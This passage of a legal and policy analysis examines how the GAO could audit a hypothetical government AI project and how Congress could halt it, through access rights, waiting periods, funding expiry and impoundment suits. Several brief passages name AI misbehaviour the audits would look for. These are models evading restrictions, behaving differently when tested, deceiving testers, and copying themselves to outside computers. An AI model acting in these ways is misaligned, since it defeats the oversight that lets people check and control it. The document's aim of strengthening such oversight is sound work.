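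The usual objection to wider access is that more people would know the secrets. But GAO's staff face the same criminal penalties for leaks as the staff of the agency that supplied the record. McClanahan also pointed out that GAO has more employees cleared for the most sensitive intelligence than the two intelligence committees have staff.

### Contractors' records

In the hypothetical project, the two private companies hold much of the evidence. The Comptroller General can subpoena a private company, but only for records that GAO already has a right to see by law or by agreement.

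For most large negotiated contracts, procurement law requires a clause that gives GAO access to the contractor's records directly related to the contract. The Supreme Court read this right narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983). GAO wanted to know what it had cost a drug company to make the products it sold to the government. The Court let GAO see the direct costs but not the company's records of research, marketing, distribution and administration. An AI company that adapted its commercial model for the government could argue that the original training run was its own research and not directly related to the contract, even though a dangerous ability or hidden flaw might have come from that run.

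A department can also avoid most procurement rules by using an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that Congress created to attract companies that don't usually work for the government. The Pentagon used one for its $200 million deal with OpenAI in 2025. The statute for Pentagon prototype agreements has required a GAO access clause in the larger ones, but it allows exceptions and a waiver. A drafter should not assume that an AI project's agreements will include such a clause unless the project's own law requires it.

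Congress has given GAO much better access before. During the pandemic, it let the Comptroller General copy records, inspect facilities, and interview officials and contractors' staff about any federal coronavirus aid. The provision, which the U.S. Code reprints under *General Duties and Powers*, also covered private entities that received the aid.

### What a technical audit needs

An audit of a payment system mostly requires documents, but a technical audit of an AI model also requires access to the model, because its developers may not know everything it can do.

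Auditors should test the version that the department intends to use and, if possible, a version without its safeguards. The second test would show what a thief could do with the model after removing the safeguards. Section 716 may not cover either test. It gives the Comptroller General the right to "inspect" a "record". Until 1982 the law listed books, documents, papers and records, and the drafters shortened the list only for consistency. A department's lawyers could argue that auditors may look at the file containing the weights but may not run the model.

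The training and test records show how the department reached its conclusions. An auditor would want the failed tests as well as the successful ones, since a team that repeats a test until the model passes can still produce a final report that looks honest. Security logs show who copied the weights, who ran the model and whether it tried to get around its restrictions. They also record how the model behaves in real use, which matters because it may behave differently when it detects a test.

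Interviews help auditors find out which records to request, but GAO has no general power to compel anyone to be interviewed. When it studied the effects of a senator's 11-month hold on military promotions, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defense leaders it approached would talk to it.

Rare behavior takes a lot of computing power to find. Suppose a model tries to copy itself to an outside computer in one run out of every 1,000. Auditors need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once, because the chance of missing it in all 3,000 is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. If each run occupies eight chips for an hour, the test takes 24,000 chip-hours, or one day on the 1,000 chips that Congress could reserve for auditors in the invented project. If the behavior occurred once in 100,000 runs, the test would take 100 days.

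GAO did some of the groundwork in *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework* (2021), which set out questions for auditors about governance, data, performance and monitoring. The framework is still useful for checking whether an agency has documented a system's purpose and who is responsible for it. But GAO published it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, for agencies using much simpler systems, and it offers little help with a model that might deceive its testers. GAO's more recent work on AI in government has been mainly about compliance. According to MeriTalk, for instance, GAO found in 2026 that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its uses of AI.

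The Treasury audit is probably better evidence of what GAO could do now. GAO's information security staff can establish who had access to a sensitive system and which controls were missing, and they could do the same for an AI project's computers. Testing the model itself would require people whom AI companies also recruit, at salaries the government rarely matches. GAO could hire an outside evaluator, provided the evaluator did not also depend on the project's companies for work.

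Even specialists may not be able to reach a firm conclusion. In October 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It was not confident its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

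Congress should expect GAO's reports to be at least this uncertain. METR's experience is also a good reason to give auditors the unredacted records, since the withheld examples changed its opinion of the monitoring.

### Requests to the invented project

The table lists requests that GAO might make to the Energy Department's project, who could refuse each one, and what Congress could write into the project's law to prevent the refusal.

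| Request | Who could refuse, and how | What the law could say |
|---|---|---|
| Spending records and computer logs | The Secretary, by delaying; a suit must wait at least 40 days | The department must answer within five days and keep all logs |
| Internal advice on whether the model passed its tests | The President or budget director, by certificate | Test results and incident reports are never grounds for a certificate |
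| Permission to run the model | The Secretary, because running a model is not inspecting a record | GAO may run and test any version |
| Interviews with staff | The employee or a manager, because GAO has no general interview power | GAO may interview anyone working on the project |
| The training company's earlier research | The company, relying on *Merck* | Access covers all work used in the model, whoever paid for it |
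| The testing company's raw results | The company, if its agreement has no access clause | Every agreement and subcontract must include one |
| Records of intelligence uses | The President, by designation, or an agency head under Directive 114 | Neither applies to the project's safety and security records |
| Work paid for by certificate | The agency that paid | The project may not accept such money |
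| Entry to restricted parts of the project | The Secretary, by not approving auditors | The Secretary must approve a fixed number of qualified GAO staff |

Most of this fits into two provisions. The first might read:

> The Comptroller General may inspect, copy, run and test any model, record, computer system or facility used in the project, whoever holds it, and may interview any person who works on the project.

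The second would carry the same rights into the companies:

> Every contract, subcontract or other agreement for the project shall give the Comptroller General the access described in this Act.

The right to run the model should be limited to testing, on machines the department has set aside, so that the auditors do not end up operating it or interfering with its use. The law should also state that it overrides section 716's limits on suits and subpoenas for the project's safety and security records. Otherwise, a President could still designate the project as foreign intelligence and leave GAO with a right it could not enforce.

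Congress has set deadlines of this kind before. In 2025 Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, said that when the Interior Department stopped answering GAO, Congress wrote a time limit into the department's funding law (The Hill, *White House budget office ‘has not been responsive’ to probes*).

A law probably could not remove every ground for refusal. The President would claim the right to keep his advisers' candid advice confidential and to protect military secrets, and courts have given weight to both claims. Congress would be wiser to write a narrow exception into the law than to leave a judge to invent one. The law could let only the President withhold a particular record, by sending the congressional committees a signed explanation within five days. He might use this power often, but Congress would learn each time what kind of record it was not seeing.

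Congress might also want to cut off the project's money when the department refuses a request. A finding by the Comptroller General could not lawfully trigger the cutoff, but the law could require the Secretary to certify every three months that the department had answered all of GAO's requests or to list the ones it had not. If he filed nothing, the next installment would not become available. A Secretary could still file a false certificate, but he would risk prosecution, and GAO could tell Congress that it was false.

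## What can follow from an audit finding

Suppose the auditors get the access they need, test the Energy Department's model, and find that it helps novices make a dangerous virus. GAO reports this to the Secretary of Energy and to Congress. The report does not oblige anyone to stop the project, because a legislative agency cannot give that order. A halt has to come from someone else, or from a law that Congress passed before the audit began.

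### Publication and hearings

The simplest consequence is embarrassment. GAO publishes the report, or sends a classified version to the committees cleared to read it, and a committee calls the Secretary to explain himself. Committees normally give a week's notice of a hearing, though they can move faster. Section 720 of title 31 also requires the head of a department to tell Congress in writing, within 180 days, what he has done about GAO's recommendations. A law on an AI project could cut that to five days.

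Compliance with GAO's recommendations is voluntary, but in a typical year GAO finds that departments have carried out between 70 and 80 percent of those it made four years earlier. Departments have reason to comply, because officials dislike hearings and committees control their budgets. However, Brookings' *New data on GAO's role in appropriations oversight* warned in 2025 that this norm might be under strain.

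Secrecy weakens the route further. If only a few dozen members of Congress may read the finding, the Secretary faces no pressure from the press or voters, and may reasonably decide to sit through a closed hearing and carry on as before.

### A new law under a fast procedure

Congress can stop the project by passing a law, but a bill can spend months in committee and then be filibustered. The fallback procedure in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act is a good model for a faster process because it set a five-day committee deadline and banned amendments. On July 31, 1986, 24 days after the *Bowsher* ruling, Reagan signed the resolution passed under that procedure.

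An AI law could include the text of a similar resolution forbidding the department to run the model described in a particular GAO report. The report could even start the procedure for considering that resolution. This would not give the Comptroller General executive power, because the report would change only Congress's agenda, and the model would stay in use until a new law took effect.

Congress already uses GAO's opinions in this way. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new regulation by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. Agencies sometimes issue a policy without calling it a regulation, and GAO then gives an opinion on whether it is one. In December 2017, GAO concluded that a bulletin on car loans was a regulation, and Congress canceled it the following May. In 2025, the Senate used the same procedure against California's stricter vehicle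 emissions rules, although GAO had concluded that the federal permissions for them were not regulations. The arrangement is lawful because members can rely on a GAO opinion or ignore it.

Either house can set aside fast procedures, however, because each controls its own rules. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count toward the deadline for a vote on the emergency behind some of President Trump's tariffs, because it wanted to avoid that vote. A majority that liked an AI project could avoid a vote on it in the same way.

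Congress may also be out of session. When Trump announced his $810 million cancellation in September 2026, the House was not due back until after the November election (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). Leaders can recall members early if they choose to. A President who supports the project can also veto the resolution, so the auditors' evidence would have to persuade two thirds of each house.

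### Money that runs out

Congress can fund the project for a short period, such as 90 days, so that a new law is needed each time to extend it rather than to stop it. In *Chadha*, Chief Justice Burger listed "durational limits on authorizations" among the controls that Congress may plainly use.

Congress needs two thirds of both houses to halt a funded project against the President's wishes, but a majority of one house, or 41 senators willing to filibuster, is enough to refuse it more money. The President cannot help the project with a veto, because a veto does not create an appropriation.

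There are several ways around an expiry date, and a drafter should close them:

- The department could commit a year's money to its contractors on the first day. An expired appropriation stops new commitments, but the government can still pay for earlier ones. The law should bar commitments that run past the period.
- The President could find other money. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the administration paid soldiers with about $8 billion that Congress had provided for military research.
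- Congress often extends the whole government's funding in one short bill. Members would then have to choose between the AI project and a shutdown, unless the law required a separate vote on the project.
- A trained model costs far less to run than to build, so another agency might pay for it. The authority to use the model should expire along with the money.

If funding can end every 90 days, the contractor will charge more to cover that risk, and good staff may leave. A two-year funding period would avoid most of that, but a finding early in the period might not affect the money for well over a year.

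### A report followed by a waiting period

A law can require the Secretary to notify Congress and then wait for a set period before first using a model. Congress can stop him only by passing a new law. Otherwise, he can go ahead when the period ends.

*Chadha* left waiting-period provisions standing. Burger contrasted the legislative veto with the process for adopting new procedural rules for the federal courts, which the Court had approved in *Sibbach v. Wilson* (1941). The Supreme Court sends the rules to Congress, and they take effect after a delay unless Congress passes a law to stop them. Unlike a legislative veto, a waiting period does not let a single house or committee change anyone's rights, because the delay comes from a statute that both houses passed and the President signed.

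Arms sales are a well-tested example. The President must tell Congress about a large sale to most countries 30 days before going ahead, but he can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration used this exception for about $8 billion of sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress used a fast procedure to pass three resolutions against some of the sales, but the House's final votes still came almost eight weeks after the announcement. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

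An AI law probably needs an emergency exception, since a court might otherwise find that the law interfered with the President's command in a war. The exception could lapse after a fixed number of days and apply only if the President personally signed a statement of the reasons for using it.

The law should also count only the days when Congress is in session. If a 30-day waiting period included recesses, the Secretary could send his notice at the start of August and finish waiting before members returned.

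A waiting period applies to something the department is about to do, such as starting a large training run, using a model for the first time or connecting it to the internet. It does not help much when the auditors discover a danger halfway through a run. A law that started a new pause whenever GAO reported a danger would let the Comptroller General halt the project by issuing a report. By contrast, the pause that the Third Circuit upheld in *Ameron* began when a company protested, and the Comptroller General could not start one himself.

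### A duty that begins with an officer's own finding

Congress can order an executive official to act once he finds certain facts. For example, a law could require the Secretary to suspend the use of a model if he finds that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. This is constitutionally safe because an executive official interprets the law and judges the facts. It is also the quickest route, since a willing Secretary could read GAO's report and stop the model the same day.

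An unwilling Secretary can decline to make the finding. Congress faced a similar problem in 2025. It had labeled some of that year's money as emergency funding, which became available only if the President labeled it that way too. GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act* describes how Trump did so on March 24 for only some of the money.

Courts offer limited help. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review a President's decision to close a naval shipyard because the statute left the choice to him. A duty on the Secretary is easier to enforce, since judges can often review a department head's decision. But courts can be slow. In 1999 several groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. In 2007 the Supreme Court told the agency to reconsider its refusal, and at the end of 2009 the agency found that the gases endangered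 the public.

Congress could instead authorize the department to use the model for only 30 days at a time, and require the Secretary to sign a new finding of safety before each period, answering any GAO report point by point. If he didn't sign, the authority to use the model would end. GAO's report would have no legal effect of its own, but the Secretary would have to answer it to keep the model in use. Some officials would balk at signing a statement they knew to be false, but others would sign it.

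### The auditor's certificate as a condition of spending

The last and most tempting route is a law that could bar the department from spending its next installment until the Comptroller General certifies that the model has passed its tests. A supporter would argue that because Congress does not have to fund the project at all, it may fund it on any condition it likes.

The Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in the airports case, where Congress did not have to hand over the airports either. The certificate is also very close to the facts of *Bowsher*, because the Comptroller General's judgment would again determine how much the executive branch could spend.

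If Congress takes the risk anyway, it should decide what happens to the money if a court strikes the condition down. The Impoundment Control Act originally let the President delay spending for policy reasons, subject to a veto by either house. *Chadha* made that veto unlawful. In *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the power to delay was invalid too, because Congress would not have granted it without the veto. An AI law could expressly provide that the spending authority ends if a court strikes down the condition. The department would then have a reason not to challenge the condition, though a contractor might.

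A safer version leaves out the certificate. Congress withholds the installment until it has received GAO's report and passed another law releasing the money.

### The Comptroller General's power to sue

Congress has given the Comptroller General one direct means of enforcement, and its record is a reason for caution about adding another. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 governs impoundment, the President's withholding or delay of money that Congress has appropriated. It lets the President propose a rescission, or cancellation, of such money and withhold it while Congress considers the proposal.

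A lawsuit comes at the end of a long procedure:

1. The President sends Congress a special message with his reasons. If he withholds money without sending one, the Comptroller General reports this to Congress, and his report takes the place of the message.
2. Congress has 45 days to pass a law canceling the money. The count skips recesses of more than three days.
3. If Congress does not pass one, the President must release the money. If he refuses, the Comptroller General sends both houses a statement explaining why he may sue.
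4. He waits another 25 days, counted in the same way.
5. He sues in the federal district court in Washington through lawyers he chooses. The court may issue any order needed to release the money, against any department or official, under section 687 as reprinted in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015).

A Comptroller General has used this power once, when Elmer Staats sued the Ford administration in 1975 over money for a housing program (*Staats v. Lynn*). According to Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated*, the case ended because the government revived the program's funding. No judge decided whether the Comptroller General could bring such a suit.

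The executive branch can end other cases in the same way. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*, the D.C. Circuit threw out a lower court's block on a broad freeze of federal grants because the White House budget office had withdrawn the memo ordering the freeze.

#### The findings of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration gave GAO far more of this work. By the summer of 2025, GAO had opened 46 impoundment investigations, according to Senator Murray's office's *Government Watchdog Finds Trump Has Illegally Impounded Funding for 4th Time*. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a web page that lists its decisions, showed these results for ten recent ones by that September:

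| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Violation | 4 |
| Mixed | 2 |
| No violation | 4 |

GAO found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, libraries and museums, the Head Start preschool program, medical research and disaster relief, according to Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment*. GAO found no violation in four other decisions, which makes budget director Russ Vought's charge of partisanship hard to accept.

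GAO did not sue. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations Remains Undecided on Lawsuits* reported that a GAO spokesperson called a lawsuit a "last resort". Raw Story's *GOP senator pushes back on pro-Trump Supreme Court ruling* reported that Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, had counted seven violations by autumn 2025 and urged GAO to sue.

GAO published three more decisions on October 7, 2026: *Department of Health and Human Services* on health research grants, *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* on community grants, and *U.S. Department of Education* on child care for students who are parents. A violation of the Act carries no penalty, so a finding by itself can bring only publicity, which sometimes helps to free the money.

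#### Who else may sue

People who lose money because of an impoundment have tried to enforce the Impoundment Control Act themselves. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office, and organizations that depended on it sued. In the D.C. Circuit's *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), Judge Karen Henderson, joined by Judge Gregory Katsas, ruled that the organizations could not enforce the Act. Congress had set up a detailed system of messages, deadlines and notice, and had authorized one official, the Comptroller General, to sue at the end of it. Henderson thought it made no sense that Congress would also have let anyone sue at any time without notice. The organizations also could not treat the violation as a constitutional one, because under *Dalton* a President who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

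Judge Florence Pan dissented. She thought a President who refuses to spend money because he dislikes the policy is claiming a power to set laws aside, which the Supreme Court rejected in 1838. She also objected that the government had not made the *Dalton* argument in its opening brief. Henderson's interpretation of the 1974 Act is plausible, but it depends on a narrow reading of a clause under which the Act does not affect anyone's claims in impoundment litigation. Pan's concern about the consequences is serious, because on Henderson's view the Act may go unenforced whenever the Comptroller General does not sue.

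Two weeks later, on August 28, the panel narrowed its ruling and the full court declined to rehear the case. The panel deleted a sentence stating that the Comptroller General could sue under the 1974 Act. The revised opinion still describes his power, and a footnote suggests that others might ask to join a suit he brings. But the panel did not decide whether the organizations could sue under the annual spending laws, or whether they could use the Act once its own procedure was complete.

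The next day the administration used that opening to try a pocket rescission, a proposal to cancel money so close to its expiry date that the money lapses before the 45 days are over. It was the first in nearly 50 years and covered $4.9 billion of foreign aid. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump withhold $4 billion of it. The justices wrote that the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the Act barred the organizations' lawsuit, but added that this was not a final decision.

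Trump repeated the maneuver in September 2026 with the $810 million for domestic programs. Within four days, GAO's lawyers wrote in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the President "may not force the expiration of budget authority" that Congress has not canceled. Roll Call reported that the White House argues the Act does not expressly prohibit the practice. GAO's reading is better because the Act requires the President to release the money unless Congress cancels it, and he cannot release money that has expired.

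Others went to court at once. The National Urban League and several local housing groups challenged part of the cancellation, according to Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026), and six states and a group that helps students from migrant families also sued. On the last night of the fiscal year, Judge Jia Cobb temporarily delayed the expiry of $56 million for housing services (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump’s funding cancellation*, 2026). The states relied on the Constitution and the annual spending laws as well as the 1974 Act, so the ruling in *Global Health Council* may not block their case.

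GAO could not have sued before the money expired, because Trump sent his message only five days before the deadline and the Comptroller General must give Congress 25 days' notice before suing. Courts in Washington can generally preserve expiring money only if somebody sues before it expires. By October 9 some Republicans wanted GAO to sue anyway, according to a headline collected in fedbudgetguy's *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, but GAO still had no confirmed head to make that decision.

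#### The constitutional doubt

A GAO lawsuit would itself face a challenge. *Buckley* held that Congress's appointees may not sue to enforce the election laws, and *Bowsher* treated the Comptroller General as subject to Congress's control. *Slaughter* strengthens the challenge by treating suits on behalf of the United States as executive work. A judge who followed *Walker v. Cheney* would also ask what injury the Comptroller General had suffered.

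There are also good arguments that GAO may sue over impoundment. An impoundment suit is against the government and protects Congress's own power over money, whereas the suits in *Buckley* were against private people who had broken a public law. A judge also makes the binding decision. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the House sue over money that Trump had moved to build a border wall, which suggests that Congress is injured when the President overrides its spending decisions. The Supreme Court later vacated that ruling because the dispute had ended. The current justices could rule either way, and if GAO lost, it could no longer even threaten to sue.

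The Comptroller General's power to sue over withheld funds would be of limited use to the overseers of an AI project, because a court could only order the government to spend the money. A suit could help if Congress paid for safety tests and the White House withheld the funds, but it could not stop a dangerous model. A new clause letting the Comptroller General sue to halt the project would be even harder to defend, since he would be enforcing safety rules rather than Congress's power of the purse.

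### How long each route takes

To compare these routes in the invented project, suppose the Secretary gives notice that he wants to use a new model, and the law makes him wait 60 days. GAO tests the model for the first 30 days and then reports that it is dangerous. Day 0 is the date of that report. Congress has a fast procedure modeled on the 1985 fallback, and the project's money comes in 90-day installments.

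The committee needs five days and the two houses another five, so a joint resolution could reach the President on day 10. He has ten days to act on it, not counting Sundays, which is usually 11 or 12 calendar days. If he vetoes it at the last moment and both houses override him within two days, the resolution becomes law on day 24. These are the earliest dates, and Congress would often take longer.

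| Route | Earliest binding halt if the President agrees | If he opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and hearings | None | None |
| Joint resolution | Day 10 | Day 24, with two thirds of both houses |
| Money that runs out | Day 45 on average, day 90 at the latest | The same |
| Waiting period | Already in force, until day 30 | The same, unless he can waive it |
| The Secretary's own finding | Day 0 | None |
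| GAO certificate for spending | The next installment, if nobody sues | Probably none, because a court would strike it down |

The funding dates assume that the auditors are equally likely to report at any point in the 90 days and that the department has not committed funds in advance.

The project's 100,000 chips would keep running in the meantime. In 24 days they could carry out about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for two training runs at the size the FRONTIER Act covers. In 90 days they could complete almost eight such runs.

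The project could deploy a model much faster than it could train one. If the model's weights took up two terabytes, someone could copy them over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. If each copy needed eight chips, the project could run 12,500 copies at once. In the ten days before Congress could finish voting, those copies would do as much work as one copy running continuously for more than 340 years.

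Congress therefore cannot rely on a vote after the finding to prevent the first use of a dangerous model. The waiting period is the only route in the table that restrains a reluctant President from day 0. With a 30-day wait, the Secretary could start using the model on the day GAO reported, but a 60-day wait would give Congress time to pass a resolution and override a veto, with six days to spare.

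If the model is already in use, or the danger appears during training, an executive official has to make the first decision. Congress can prepare for this by dividing training into stages, each with its own notice and a shorter wait, so that auditors can report at regular points when their findings could still affect the project.

If the project improved its model every month, the department would be right to object that a 60-day wait for each version would keep it permanently behind its own research, and perhaps behind a rival country's. The law would need to exempt small updates, which would give the Secretary a reason to call a new model an update. Congress could reduce that temptation by tying the wait to something measurable, such as the computing power used since the last version that GAO tested. The auditors could check that figure against the logs and tell Congress if the Secretary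 had got it wrong.
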